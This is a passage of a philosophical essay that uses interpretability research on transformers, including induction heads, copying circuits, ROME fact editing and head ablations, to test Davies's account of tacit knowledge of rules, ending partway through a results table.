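Nearness is nonetheless a poor substitute for a shared property. If "coffee" shares a property with "tea", and "tea" shares the same property with "soup", then "coffee" shares it with "soup". Nearness doesn't carry over in this way, and a chain of small steps can lead from any word to almost any other. Nearness also depends on every dimension, while a mechanism may read only some of them. Let "gleam" be (1, 0, 1), "glow" (1, 0, 0) and "dream" (0, 1, 1), with the third number recording the vowel sound. "Gleam" is 1 unit away from "glow" and about 1.41 away from "dream", but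 a head that reads only the third number treats "gleam" and "dream" identically and ignores "glow". The rhyming head that Luger and colleagues found in Claude 3.5 Haiku works roughly this way.

The inputs therefore need to agree only in the respects that the mechanism reads. This requirement is closer to Davies's original condition than to the weaker one, because a direction in a vector space is a physical property of the network's state, just as the activity of a single unit is. Two patterns that differ unit by unit can have the same value along that direction. This also somewhat weakens Davies's third premise. The patterns for coffee in a cup and coffee in a tin may differ a great deal, but the argument needs them to differ in the directions that the relevant mechanism reads, and the mere fact that the patterns vary doesn't show that they do.

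A further difficulty is that the embedding layer assigns vectors to single tokens rather than prompts, so it can't bring "The Eiffel Tower is located in" close to "To see the Eiffel Tower, I need to go to". If those prompts come to share a mechanism, later layers must first have produced something similar in both.

### What editing a fact shows

As evidence that a transformer is causally systematic, Budding cites *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022), which looked for where a language model stores a fact and then tried to change the fact there. To find the place, Meng and colleagues corrupted the network's activations so that it no longer gave the right answer, then restored them piece by piece until the answer came back. This method, called causal tracing, pointed to the MLPs in the middle layers, at the last token of the subject's name ("Tower"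 in "Eiffel Tower").

They then treated a matrix in one of these MLPs as an associative memory of the kind that Bietti and colleagues later found in the copying circuit. The vector k that the network produces at "Tower" is the cue, or key, and the matrix returns a value that carries facts about the tower. To move the tower to Rome, they added a single outer product to the matrix:

W ← W + u cᵀ

Here c is a vector that responds strongly to k and weakly to the keys of other subjects, and u is the change needed in the value. An outer product has rank one, so the method is called rank-one model editing, or ROME.

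They measured two things that matter for tacit knowledge. Generalisation is how often the edit makes the new answer more probable than the old one on paraphrases of the original prompt. Specificity is how often the correct answer remains more probable than the new one for other subjects that had the same answer, such as other buildings in Paris.

| Model | Generalisation after the edit | Specificity after the edit | Specificity before any edit |
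|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 96.4% | 75.4% | 78.1% |
| GPT-J | 99.1% | 78.9% | 83.0% |

Budding writes that a network causally systematic for all inputs would score 100 per cent on both measures. That standard is too strict for specificity. The unedited GPT-J gave the right answer the higher probability only 83 per cent of the time, so most of the shortfall existed before the edit, which lowered the score by about 4 points. But both measures are also lenient, because they compare the probabilities of two answers and don't test whether the model would actually give either.

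She treats the results as preliminary evidence. She says some edits may have missed the common factor, and common factors may not be sharply separated in a network where the same units take part in unrelated processes. A fact might also be spread over several layers. She also cites *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023), which found that edits elsewhere worked about as well as edits in the places causal tracing picked out. How strongly tracing pointed to a layer barely predicted whether an edit there would succeed. She therefore cautions that causal tracing may not reliably find the common factor, if there is one.

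The added term is a common factor in the answers about Rome because the researchers put it there, regardless of what produced the earlier answers about Paris. The generalisation scores do support the claim that different prompts produce nearly the same key, since otherwise one added term could not change all their answers together. The scores are therefore better evidence that the internal states share a property than that the old answers had a common cause, although Budding presents them chiefly as evidence of a common cause.

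They also provide little evidence for the weaker condition. The paraphrases all contain the subject's name, so the inputs share a string of tokens and are not merely near one another. To test nearness, one would have to edit the fact about the Eiffel Tower and then ask about the tower using a description instead of its name.

Later work found that editing a fact in a model often fails to change what the model says about the fact's consequences, although Budding mentions a model that, once told the tower was in Berlin, described passing the Brandenburg Gate on the way to it. *MQuAKE* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2023) tested this systematically with questions that combine an edited fact with others, and found that models that recalled the new fact often failed to use it. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) reached a similar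 conclusion. In *Model Editing at Scale Leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024), Gupta and colleagues made many edits in sequence, and the model lost earlier edits and other abilities, first slowly and then abruptly.

The missing consequences matter because of the mirror constraint. An articulated theory would have one axiom that puts the Eiffel Tower in Paris and another that puts Paris in France. The derivation of "the Eiffel Tower is in France" uses both, so it shares an axiom with the derivation of "the Eiffel Tower is in Paris", and under the constraint the two answers should share a cause. If an edit changes the tower's location to Rome and the model still outputs that it is in France, then either the model stores the country separately or the edit was made outside the shared state. The factual case leaves both possibilities open and is at best an argument for tacit knowledge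 of a rule that covers paraphrases.

### One vector for each token

The copying circuit is a cleaner test because researchers know what its inputs are and which weights act on them. Davies's third premise describes networks in which context alters a representation from the start, and transformers don't begin that way. When training ends, the embedding table holds one vector for the token "coffee", and the model starts from that vector in "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee" alike. Budding describes a word embedding as containing information about the word's context. This is true of the running vector in later layers, and it is also true that training shapes the embedding according to the contexts in which a word usually occurs. But the context of a particular text does not alter the embedding. (GPT-2 also adds a vector for the position at the start, so "coffee" starts out differently at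 positions 6 and 60, but the token's own part is the same.)

This constancy holds for tokens, not words. A vocabulary typically has separate tokens for a word with and without a capital letter, and with and without a leading space. "Cat" followed later by "cat" is therefore not a repetition under the copying rule, though a model may learn to treat it as one.

By the time the induction head acts, context has come in. The running vector at the second "cat" is then e + c, where e is the embedding of "cat" and c is everything that earlier layers have added. The head's query is

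Q (e + c) = Q e + Q c

The first term, e, is the same in every text, so subtracting c always leaves the same vector, whereas subtracting the cup, the tin and the bush in Smolensky's example left three different things. The first term is exactly constant in a model without MLPs, apart from a step that rescales the running vectors. In a larger model, an earlier layer could write something that partly cancels e, and the head might then read a feature computed from the token instead of the embedding itself.

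For the token rules, the circuit can meet Davies's condition in its original form, without appeal to nearness. All the texts in which "cat" returns share a physical component at the last position. This component corresponds to the token's identity and determines which marks the head's query will match.

### Repetition as a shared property

The general rule is a harder case because two texts can fall under it without having a token in common. The copying rule covers both "cat sat ... cat" and "dog seven ... dog", but in the one-hot vectors of the ten-token circuit, no slot contains a 1 for both examples. The two texts share only the fact that their last token has occurred before.

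The mark from the previous-token head doesn't qualify by itself as a shared property, though it looks promising because the circuit uses it to prepare for the match. "Preceded by cat" and "preceded by dog" are different vectors, so the mark differs from one token to another just as the embeddings do. The mark is also present whether or not a token repeats. In "start cat sat on the", position 3 carries the mark "preceded by cat" even though "cat" never appears again.

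The mark lets the head compare its query directly with the key at B's position. In the ten-token circuit, every match between the two scores 5, whatever the token.

| Candidate | Same for every A? | Present only if A has returned? |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding of A at the last position | no | no |
| Mark "preceded by A" at B's position | no | no |
| Agreement between the last token and an earlier mark | yes | yes |
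| Attention score of 5 at B's position | yes | yes |

The score is a good shared property for the copying step, since it directs the head's attention to B. But the matching step produces the score, so the score can't trigger that step. The matching step can respond only to the agreement, which is a relation between two states.

A relation can apparently be a syntactic property. One reason to doubt this is that causes seem to act through the states themselves. On this view, "cat" and "cat" have one effect, "dog" and "dog" have another, and the sameness found in both pairs has no effect of its own. But a pair of scales balances when the two pans carry equal weights, whether they hold lead or feathers and however heavy they are within the instrument's range. To explain why it balanced, one has to mention that the weights were equal. That equality is a physical fact about the two pans together,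 and the scales are a mechanism that responds to it.

A stricter reading of Davies's condition would also exclude too much. If the inputs had to share something that each has by itself, no system could tacitly know a rule about sameness. A conventional computer that checks whether two words are spelled alike might get "cat" and "cat" on one occasion and "dog" and "dog" on another. These pairs have no more in common than the copying circuit's inputs do, yet one comparison routine plainly handles both. Davies's condition was supposed to explain how a common mechanism is possible, so it would be odd to read it as ruling out one of the simplest common mechanisms.

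Another worry is that "the same token twice" is only an abbreviation for "cat twice, or dog twice, or seven twice" and so on through the vocabulary. If so, the shared property is as contrived as the property of being treated alike. Whether this is so depends on how the circuit detects the match. If each token has its own slot, only the slot for "cat" contributes to the dot product when "cat" returns. The circuit then has ten detectors, one for each token, that happen to feed into the same score, and the relation is a disjunction.

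With overlapping vectors, the same dot product works differently. If "cat" is (0.6, 0.8) and "dog" is (−0.8, 0.6), the agreement of each with itself is

cat: 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.36 + 0.64 = 1

dog: (−0.8) × (−0.8) + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.64 + 0.36 = 1

Both dimensions contribute to both scores. Any vector of length 1 would agree with itself to degree 1, including one for a token not yet added, so here all repetitions are alike in a single respect, which is this agreement. A trained head has no room for a separate slot for each token, so its detector can't be a row of separate switches, though it may still respond more strongly to some tokens than others.

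Budding's weaker condition doesn't help with any of this. Nearness in embedding space would group "cat sat ... cat" with "dog sat ... dog" because cats and dogs are alike, and put "seven sat ... seven" somewhere else. The copying rule treats all three the same. For literal copying, nearness can even do harm. Suppose that the vectors for "cat" and "dog" have a dot product of 0.6, so that a match between them scores 3 instead of 0, and let the text be

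start dog sat cat seven cat

The rule's answer is "seven". The head gives "seven" a weight of 0.86 and "sat", which came after "dog", a weight of 0.12. It gives the right answer, but the similarity between the animals has drawn some attention to "sat".

The weaker condition is more plausible where a model follows a looser rule. When Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Aunt" with "Sally", or when the heads that Feucht and colleagues describe copy whole words, the inputs may agree only roughly and in several respects at once. We would still want to know which directions the head reads and how closely the inputs agree along them. The circuit for exact token copying meets Davies's original condition, provided that relations count as properties, as they should.

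### How exact the mirror has to be

No trained head gives every repetition exactly the same score, so Davies would presumably say that the copying rule is only approximately true of it. How much of a concession this would be depends on what "approximately" means.

*Connectionism, competence, and explanation* (1990) contrasts two ways a tidy theory can relate to an untidy network. On the first account, which it calls Newtonian and attributes to Smolensky, the theory describes an idealised subset of the network's behaviour, but embodying the theory, explicitly or tacitly, is not what makes the network behave as it does. On the second, the "rogue" account, one part or aspect of the system does embody the theory, while another does not.

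If the first account were right about copying, the network would conform to the rule, with a few errors, but nothing inside it would correspond to the rule. The second account seems closer to what researchers have found in transformers, where much of the departure from the rule comes from outside the circuit. After "cat seven ... cat", for example, other parts of the network may raise the score of "sat" because it often follows "cat" in ordinary text. The final prediction then combines the copying rule with other influences, but the rule can still be true of the circuit, just as the law of inertia still holds for a ball that curves as it rolls across a sloping table.

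Approximation inside the circuit is a different matter. Let m(A) be the matching score that the head gives when token A returns. For a strict mirror of the general rule, m(A) would have to be the same for every A. In the six-token text from the worked example ("start red cat sat on cat"), changing this score has the following effects:

| Matching score m(A) | Attention to "sat" | Probability of "sat" |
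|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.988 | more than 99.9% |
| 5 | 0.967 | more than 99.9% |
| 4 | 0.916 | 99.9% |
| 1 | 0.352 | 54% |

In a short text, it makes almost no difference to the output whether a token's score is 4 or 6. A head's scores could therefore vary considerably between tokens while it still copied every token almost perfectly. The differences matter more in longer texts. In a text of 501 tokens where only one position matches, a score of 5 gives that position just 0.23 of the attention, because the 500 other positions each take a little. A head that works over long texts needs higher scores, and it will fail first on the tokens with the lowest ones.

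Good copying is weak evidence that the mirror is exact, so we have to look at the scores themselves. But there seems to be no reason to require them to match to the last decimal. A pair of scales still responds to equality of weight if a little rust makes the left pan stick. Syst, if built from real devices, would also respond to the b in "bat" and the b in "big" with minute differences in timing and voltage, so Davies's strict condition would fail for every physical system. Davies needs a way to tell tolerable differences from ones that matter.

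A natural standard is whether the differences have a pattern that another theory would capture. If m(A) varies slightly and without order, the general rule is the best account of the causes, and the variation is noise in the mechanism. If the score is high for common tokens and near zero for rare ones, a rule restricted to common tokens mirrors the head better. Calling the general rule approximately true just because common tokens make up most of any text would then be a mistake. We can't choose between the general rule and the token rules by the size of the differences alone, since a list of token rules can produce very uniform scores and a single mechanism can produce rather uneven ones.

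## Whether the circuit is one mechanism

Davies's definition requires a common factor behind many transitions but gives little guidance on what counts as one factor, which leaves it open to two opposite objections. Almost every machine has some part involved in everything it does, so a common factor may be too easy to find. But a large transformer has many heads that copy, so the single mechanism the definition seems to require may not exist.

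### Networks and look-up tables

Schröder (1998), in *Knowledge of Rules, Causal Systematicity, and the Language of Thought*, objected that Davies's criterion puts distributed networks in the same class as look-up tables. A look-up table stores a separate answer for each input, as List does, and so fails the criterion. If Davies is right that inputs with the same meaning share no syntactic property in a distributed network, the network fails too. Schröder found this grouping counterintuitive. Unlike a table, a trained network uses the same connections for many inputs and can often handle an input that was not in its training data.

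He therefore proposed a modified account of causal systematicity, which he linked to the idea that several dispositions can have the same categorical base, the physical structure that gives a thing its dispositions. For example, copper's free electrons are the base of both its disposition to conduct electricity and its disposition to conduct heat. A network's weights might likewise be the single base of its dispositions to predict "sat" after "cat sat ... cat" and "seven" after "dog seven ... dog". In a lookup table, these two dispositions have different bases, because each depends on its own entry.

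But someone could just as well call the whole table the base of all its dispositions. The table also needs a device that finds the right entry and outputs it, and this same device takes part in every transition. Similarly, a conventional computer uses the same processor for every step of every program. If shared parts like these were enough, the machine with 2.5 billion instructions would tacitly know the copying rule, and tacitly knowing a rule would be no different from conforming to it.

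Schröder also argued that an implicit rule might be psychologically real without causing anything. This would suit a network in which no single rule has a component of its own, but it gives up the causal requirement that made Davies's answer to Quine informative. For copying, there is less need to give it up. If a head has no separate cause for each token rule, it may still have one for the general rule. (Another of Schröder's criticisms concerns the language of thought, a hypothetical system of inner sentences. He held that Davies's notion of a syntactic property is too weak to show that causally systematic processes need one.)

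### Three conditions on a common factor

One way to exclude the reader is to require that the factor explain why a particular input produces a particular output. Suppose that a machine has an entry for every pair of tokens A B, and that each entry contains B. Given "cat sat ... cat", the reader looks up the entry for "cat sat", and the machine outputs "sat". If someone rewrites the entries so that each contains A instead, the machine will output "cat", although the reader hasn't changed. The reader explains why the output matches the entry, but only the entries explain why the output is B. A faulty reader that always went one entry too far would also change every output, but the wrong outputs would depend on the order of the entries.

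The processor fails this condition for the same reason. A program with one general instruction for copying and a program with 2.5 billion particular ones can run on the same chip, so the chip can't explain the difference between them. All heads share the formula for attention, so it is like the chip in this respect, unlike the matrices that make one head copy and another do something else.

An induction head differs from the machine that reads from a table, although a sceptic could reply that the head is only a reader too, with the text as its table. The head does fetch "sat" from the text, but the text is the input, and the copying rule is to predict whatever came after A in the text. The machine's table is internal and isn't part of that rule. Once the machine has found that "sat" followed "cat", it still needs the right table entry to get from that fact to the answer, while the head needs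 only what it has found and its general way of copying.

The whole network meets the explanatory condition, since it explains why the model predicted "sat". But it also explains every other prediction the model makes, such as "Paris" after "The capital of France is". This suggests a second condition, that the factor must be specific to the pattern being explained.

Real heads don't meet this condition perfectly. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien et al., 2022) studies how GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Two induction heads contribute to this completion, although "Mary" is not the token that followed "John". At the second "John", they attend to the token after the first one, as induction heads should. Later heads use their output mainly to locate the first "John" and steer the model away from that name. The researchers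 replaced the outputs of these induction heads, and of other heads that detect repetition, with outputs from altered sentences. Changing the positions did at least 88 per cent of the damage done by tampering directly with the later heads. Changing the names but not the positions did less than 8 per cent.

A component should count as specific if it makes the same contribution wherever it is used. Requiring it to have only one use seems too strict, because that would exclude these heads even though their matching step is the same in both tasks. The step is part of a broader pattern, finding the place after an earlier occurrence, and the copying rule describes one use of this pattern. The whole network would not count as specific, because it doesn't make the same contribution across its uses in any interesting sense.

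In a machine that only copies, the table and its reader, taken together, still meet these two conditions, because they explain which token comes out and have no other use. But one can delete the entry for "cat sat" without changing any other case. To exclude them, a third condition requires that the factor have no part whose deletion removes a single case and nothing else.

The ten-token circuit meets this condition for pairs. Its matching and copying matrices each have ten nonzero entries, and setting any one of them to 0 affects ten pairs. A researcher can stop the circuit from copying "sat" after "cat" without affecting other pairs, by writing −5 where the query for "cat" meets the current slot for "sat". But that entry was previously 0, so the change adds an exception instead of deleting a part. The circuit fails the condition for tokens because deleting the matching entry for "cat" affects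 no other token's matching, as expected of a circuit with token rules.

Deleting is harder to distinguish from adding in a trained head. In the earlier calculation with random vectors, only 1 of the roughly 66 points that "cat" scored came from its own term, so a researcher would have to subtract 66 times that term to stop the copying. Other tokens would lose only 1/768 of their scores on average. We therefore can't use the effect on other tokens to determine whether a head has one state or many. That still depends on how much of the token's copying came from its own term.

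The table below assumes that the reader serves only the copying table and that the whole network copies by means of the circuit.

| Candidate for the common factor | Explains which token comes out? | Specific to copying? | Impossible to delete one pair alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader of the table | no | yes | yes |
| Table and reader together | yes | yes | no |
| Processor | no | no | yes |
| Whole network | yes | no | yes |
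| Copying circuit | yes | mostly | yes |

All three conditions are needed because the reader, the table with its reader, and the whole network each fail a different one. The third also makes Schröder's proposal more definite by specifying that two dispositions have the same base, in the relevant sense, if no part of the base serves only one of them.

### Several heads for one rule

Barez and colleagues describe a previous-token head and an induction head as together sufficient for copying in a small two-layer model. But trained models rarely have only one such pair. The ordinary models in *Copy-Paste Language Models*, for example, had more than a dozen induction heads. If each of them copies, it's not obvious that the model has a single mechanism for copying.

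Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, investigated what the additional heads do. They trained a two-layer transformer without MLPs, with eight heads in each layer, on sequences of images and labels. Each sequence showed two handwritten characters, each followed by its label, and then repeated one of the characters. The model had to give that character's label. The labels changed at random from sequence to sequence, so the model couldn't memorize them and had to copy from the sequence in front of it. The characters correspond to A and the labels to B.

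Fifty characters and five labels gave 78,400 training sequences. The trained model was 99.99 per cent accurate and also did well on characters and label combinations not in its training data. All eight heads in the second layer behaved to some degree like induction heads. The strongest, Head 3, was also the first to develop.

Disabling Head 3 reduced accuracy only to about 98 per cent, and disabling any one of the other seven heads made almost no difference. Singh and colleagues then disabled all the heads in the second layer except one. The model was right about 98 per cent of the time with only Head 3 active, 75 per cent with only Head 2 and 65 per cent with only Head 5. Choosing at random between the two labels in the sequence would give 50 per cent. Turning the heads back on one by one, from the strongest to the weakest, reduced the model's error at every step. The heads' effects therefore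 add up, and the seven weaker heads together do about as well as Head 3.

The model had more heads than it needed. When Singh and colleagues trained it with only one working head in the second layer, it learned the task almost perfectly whichever head they chose, though more slowly. The first layer had some redundancy too. One of its three previous-token heads supplied at least three induction heads, and the strongest induction head drew on all three previous-token heads, so the heads in the two layers didn't form separate pairs.

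### Duplicates and divisions

Whether extra heads are a problem for Davies depends on how they divide the copying. Suppose two induction heads in the ten-token circuit attend in the same way and both copy all ten tokens, but each multiplies the current slots by 5 instead of 10. Together they do exactly what the original head did. If one fails, the score of "sat" after "cat sat ... cat" falls from 9.67 to 4.84, and its probability falls from more than 99.9 per cent to 93 per cent. The same happens with every other pair of different tokens.

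Suppose instead that one head copies five of the tokens at full strength and the other copies the remaining five. While both work, the outputs are again the same. But if the head that copies "sat" fails, the probability of "sat" drops to about 10 per cent, no better than a guess among ten tokens. Pairs that end in one of the other head's tokens are unaffected.

The duplicates satisfy the mirror constraint, since each of them helps to cause all the copying that the general axiom covers. The definition of tacit knowledge does not require a common factor to be the only one. A reader built like Syst, but with a spare set of fifteen devices that always worked alongside the first, would still know the letter-sound rules. A teacher who wanted to change the sound of initial b would have to adjust two devices, but would not have to make separate adjustments for words such as "bat" and "big".

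If two heads copy different tokens, they don't satisfy the mirror constraint for the general copying rule, because neither head helps to cause all the copying. Each head amounts to tacit knowledge of a restricted rule, such as "copy if the token is one of these five". With more heads, each copying fewer tokens, the model would come closer to a list of rules for individual tokens.

It may seem arbitrary to count two duplicates as two mechanisms in the first place. If both heads have the same attention weights, then what they add to the running vector at position i is

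Σⱼ aᵢⱼ W₁ xⱼ + Σⱼ aᵢⱼ W₂ xⱼ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ (W₁ + W₂) xⱼ

The right-hand side describes a single head with the matrix W₁ + W₂. The number of heads then reflects only how the designers divided up the weights, and one larger head would do the same copying. But we can also write this sum when each head copies different tokens, so the sum alone doesn't make the heads a single common factor. The deletion condition separates the two cases, because removing either part of the sum weakens the copying of all tokens equally when the heads are duplicates, but stops the copying of only some tokens when the heads divide them.

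Wang and colleagues use a similar example of a model with two identical circuits, each able to produce the answer alone. Disabling either one alone has no effect, so a careless researcher could conclude that neither matters. They say a complete explanation must include both, and Davies can agree. They also doubt that training would select for perfect duplicates. Two heads are more likely to look redundant because the researcher has tested them on only a small part of what the model does. The copying rule covers the whole vocabulary, so heads that look like duplicates on a few names might still divide the remaining tokens between them.

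Singh and colleagues looked for such a division in their own model by testing whether the later heads had specialised in whatever Head 3 got wrong. The evidence was mixed. On its own, Head 3 failed on 1,553 training sequences. If the other heads had specialised in those sequences, they should have done better on them than elsewhere, but they generally did worse. Head 5, for instance, was right on 56 per cent of them, compared with 65 per cent overall. Those sequences seem to have been harder for every head.

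Testing the copying step alone gave a different result. The researchers forced each head to attend to exactly the right label, so any mistakes had to come from copying. Head 3 made relatively more mistakes on two of the five labels, while Heads 1 and 5 made almost none on those two. This looks like a small division of labour in copying. It doesn't weaken the case for the general rule much, because Head 3 still copied all five labels well. But the experiment used only five labels, so it provides little evidence about copying across a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens.

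### Heads in reserve

Wang and colleagues found a more puzzling kind of redundancy in GPT-2 small. In the sentence about Mary and John, three heads attend to "Mary" from the end of the sentence and copy the name. These name mover heads find "Mary" by avoiding the repeated name, whereas induction heads look for what followed an earlier token. But the output-value matrices of both kinds of head copy in much the same way. When the researchers passed single names through the name movers' matrices, the input name was among the five top-scoring tokens more than 95 per cent of the time, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head.

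To check that they hadn't missed any other heads of this kind, Wang and colleagues disabled all three at once, replacing each head's output with its average over similar sentences about three unrelated people. To their surprise, the margin by which "Mary" outscored "John" shrank by only 5 per cent, because other heads that had contributed little to the answer before now compensated for the loss. The researchers identified eight of these heads and called them backup name mover heads.

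Only four of the eight heads behaved much like the original name movers. Two others attended equally to both names and copied both, and the remaining two attended mainly to the repeated name. Part of the recovery came from heads that normally lower the score of the name they attend to. With the name movers gone, these heads opposed the right answer less, and one began to support it. So the model's answers were nearly as good as before, but their causes had changed considerably.

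An inactive backup head doesn't count against the claim that the working heads are the common factor. Davies's definition concerns what causes the transitions, and an inactive backup doesn't cause them, just as a standby generator doesn't power the lights while the mains supply is working. If the mains fails and the generator starts, the lights have a new common cause. Similarly, a model that lost its induction heads and continued copying with other heads could still tacitly know the copying rule, provided that the replacements covered all the pairs. If they covered only some, or if a different replacement handled each group of tokens, the model would have lost the general rule even if its average performance had hardly changed.

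It's unclear why models develop backups. Wang and colleagues suspected dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of the network and so favors networks that can work without any one part. But Singh and colleagues trained their model without dropout, and it still had more induction heads than it needed. Those heads were all active at the same time, though, so dropout might still help explain why some heads in GPT-2 contribute little until others fail.

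### Copying tokens and copying meanings

Some of the heads that Feucht and colleagues studied copy token by token and others copy whole words, even when they produce the same output. To find them, the researchers used an interchange intervention, which replaces an internal state in one run of a network with the corresponding state from another run. The first text contained a random sequence, then a word such as "waxwing", which the model reads as the three tokens "w", "ax" and "wing", and then the random sequence again. In the second text, random tokens replaced the whole first half, so there was nothing to copy. The researchers took a head's output from the first run, just before "w" was due, and put it into the second run.

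If a word begins with the tokens "w" and "ax", a head that copies one token at a time should make "w" more likely as the next token. Feucht and colleagues also measured whether the head made "ax" more likely as the token after that, in which case it was probably copying the whole word. They scored every head in four open models of about 7 or 8 billion parameters and found little overlap between the best token copiers and the best word copiers. When the next word was "windowpane", token heads attended to its first token, "window", while word heads attended to its last, "ane".

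They then disabled the highest-scoring heads of each kind and gave the models lists of ten words to copy or translate. Without token heads, Llama-2-7b could no longer copy lists of random tokens, but it could still translate. Without word heads, it did worse at translation, synonyms and antonyms, but it could still copy random tokens. It could copy ordinary English words in both cases. Two of the other models gave similar results, but the effects of disabling token heads were less clear in the fourth, Pythia.

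With 32 token heads disabled, Llama-2-7b paraphrased a sentence it was asked to repeat, writing "on his lines" where the original had "to his lines" and changing the order of the clauses. Llama-3-8b, also with token heads disabled, was asked to repeat a short Python program and wrote a more compact one that did the same thing. Feucht and colleagues compare this to a patient who, after a brain injury, read "canary" aloud as "parrot" and "college" as "school". He had apparently lost the route from letters to sounds but could still get from a written word to its meaning.

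Copying can have a common cause even if a model that repeats "windowpane" uses two mechanisms at once. Token heads can copy both random tokens and English words, so they can serve every pair the copying rule covers. Word heads add a second cause for some of those pairs, and they also do things the rule doesn't cover. When the researchers moved the outputs of word heads from a prompt that translated Spanish into Italian to one that translated Japanese into Chinese, the model gave the Chinese translation of the word from the Spanish prompt. The word heads seem to follow a different rule, roughly "produce a word with the same meaning", which gives the same result as the copying rule when the task is to repeat English.

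The patient's reading suggests why a second route need not matter. Most people who can read "bat" by its letters also recognise the word as a whole. They still know the letter-sound rules, because they can use them on a string they have never seen. For the copying rule, random tokens are the equivalent of an unfamiliar string, and the model depends on its token heads to copy them.

The separation isn't perfect, since one of the best token copiers in Llama-2-7b also attended to the ends of words. Feucht and colleagues suggest that some heads may just copy the next "thing", whether it is a token or a word. Their results also don't show that the token heads are one mechanism. Each head's score is an average over many random tokens, so two heads with the same score could copy the same tokens or entirely different ones. To find out, one would have to repeat Singh and colleagues' comparison of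 labels in a large model, token by token.

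## What interventions and training show

The pair rules, the token rules and the general rule all predict the same outputs from an intact copying circuit. Their predictions differ only when part of the circuit is missing or altered. Budding uses this kind of difference to answer Quine.

### Loss, learning and revision

Suppose that training on the ten-token vocabulary has so far repeated only five of its hundred pairs: "cat sat", "sat dog", "dog seven", "seven red" and "red cat". A model that learns pair rules can copy those five pairs. Each of the five tokens has come first once and second once, so a model that learns token rules has five matching axioms and five copying axioms, which combine to cover 25 pairs. A model that has learned the general rule can copy all hundred, including "blue on", although neither "blue" nor "on" has appeared in a repeated pair.

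| Theory | Losing the state for one axiom stops | Practice on the five pairs is enough to copy | Revising one pair also changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair rules | 1 pair | 5 pairs | no other pair |
| Token rules | 10 pairs | 25 pairs | the 9 others with the same first token, or the same second token |
| General rule | all 100 pairs | all 100 pairs | the 99 others |

Overlapping vectors make the last column harder to interpret. If further training subtracts part of the term for "sat" in the earlier example with random vectors, every other token loses only 1/768 as much as "sat" on average, so the head seems to have a separate rule for "sat". But if training does the same for half the vocabulary, the roughly 25,000 subtracted terms overlap with all the others, and the tokens in the other half lose 97 per cent as much as the retrained ones. The same head then looks like a single mechanism rather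 than a list of rules. A fair test of revision therefore has to retrain many tokens and measure the effect on the rest.

### The sudden onset of copying

Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training and measured how much better each model predicted the 500th token of a text than the 50th, in nats, a unit of prediction error. In models with more than one layer, this advantage rose from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4 in a short period, roughly between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training. (An advantage of 0.4 nats means the model gives the right token about one and a half times the probability at position 500 that it does at position 50.) Induction heads formed in the same period. One-layer models never developed induction heads, and their advantage stayed small.

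The change also produced new mistakes. In the opening paragraph of a Harry Potter novel, the models became much better at predicting the end of "Dursleys", a name that had already appeared, but worse at predicting "Potter" when it first followed "Mrs", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before. A mechanism that copies whatever followed the current token last time would be expected to make this mistake. The mistake is evidence against pair rules learned one by one for their usefulness, but token rules would also produce it.

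The suddenness may favour the general rule over the token rules, which would probably be learned one by one, with common tokens first. *Out-of-distribution generalization via composition* reports an experiment that seems to test this. The researchers trained a two-layer transformer with one head per layer on sequences from a vocabulary of 64 tokens, some much more common than others. Each sequence contained a segment of 10 to 19 tokens that occurred twice. They also tested the model on sequences with longer repeated segments, in which all 64 tokens were equally likely. For about 2,000 steps the model learned little except which tokens were common. Then its accuracy rose abruptly on both kinds of sequence. Rare tokens count as much as common ones in the test with equally likely tokens, so if the model had learned token by token, its accuracy there should have risen slowly.

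A set of separate token rules could also take effect all at once, however. Copying can't work until the previous-token head does, and the rules might already be in place in the second layer when that head forms. The order of training steps that Bietti and colleagues analysed is consistent with this, since the copying matrix comes first and the previous-token head last. Another experiment by Olsson and colleagues is also consistent with it. They let each position's key mix with the key of the position before, which supplies the mark "preceded by A" without a separate head. One-layer models then went through the sudden change too, and deeper models went through it earlier. The timing thus depends on a part that every copied pair needs, whether the rest of the circuit is general or a list.

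Tracking each token through the jump could distinguish between these explanations. The 64-token experiment includes a suitable measure, the share of tokens that match their own mark better than any other token's mark. If common tokens met this criterion long before rare ones, token rules would be the better explanation, even if the model's outputs changed suddenly.

*Language Models "Grok" to Copy* (2024) reports that copying accuracy jumped at about 15 billion tokens, although the training loss had levelled off after 5 billion. Three models with different batch sizes (the amount of text processed before each update to the weights) learned to copy after about 38,000 updates, even though they had trained on different amounts of text. If a model had to learn each pair separately, larger batches should have reduced the number of updates needed, because each batch would have covered more pairs.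 This result is some evidence against pair rules, though not against the other two theories.

Training can also weaken a model's ability to copy. *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data* (2022) describes models that overfitted a part of their training data that was repeated many times. Their matching scores and their ability to copy text both fell, by more than the general decline in prediction would suggest. In a two-layer model, a head that associates particular tokens seems to have replaced the induction head entirely. The copying scores are averages over many tokens, so they show that copying declined overall but not whether it declined equally for all tokens.

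Good performance before and after a jump can also have different causes. In Singh and colleagues' model, the first-layer heads helped reduce the error directly early in training, possibly by a cruder method. After training, cutting their direct path to the output lowered accuracy only from 99.99 to 99.98 per cent. By then they mattered only because they supplied input to the second-layer heads.

### What disabling heads can separate

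Olsson and colleagues disabled attention heads more than 50,000 times across a series of models. In small models without MLPs, induction heads accounted for almost all of the improvement in prediction between the 50th token and the 500th. For their largest models, they had no such results and relied mainly on the fact that induction heads formed at about the same time as in-context learning improved.

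*Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, by Crosbie and Shutova, reports results for larger models. In one task, the model sees ten labelled strings of letters and has to label another. Strings such as "X H X H" get the label "Foo" and random strings get "Bar", so guessing would be right half the time. Crosbie and Shutova took the heads with the highest matching scores and replaced their outputs with average outputs, then did the same to random heads in the same layers for comparison. In a further test, they left the heads running but blocked their attention to tokens that followed earlier occurrences of the current token.

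| Accuracy on repeated letters | Llama-3-8B | InternLM2-20B |
|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 91.3% | 88.1% |
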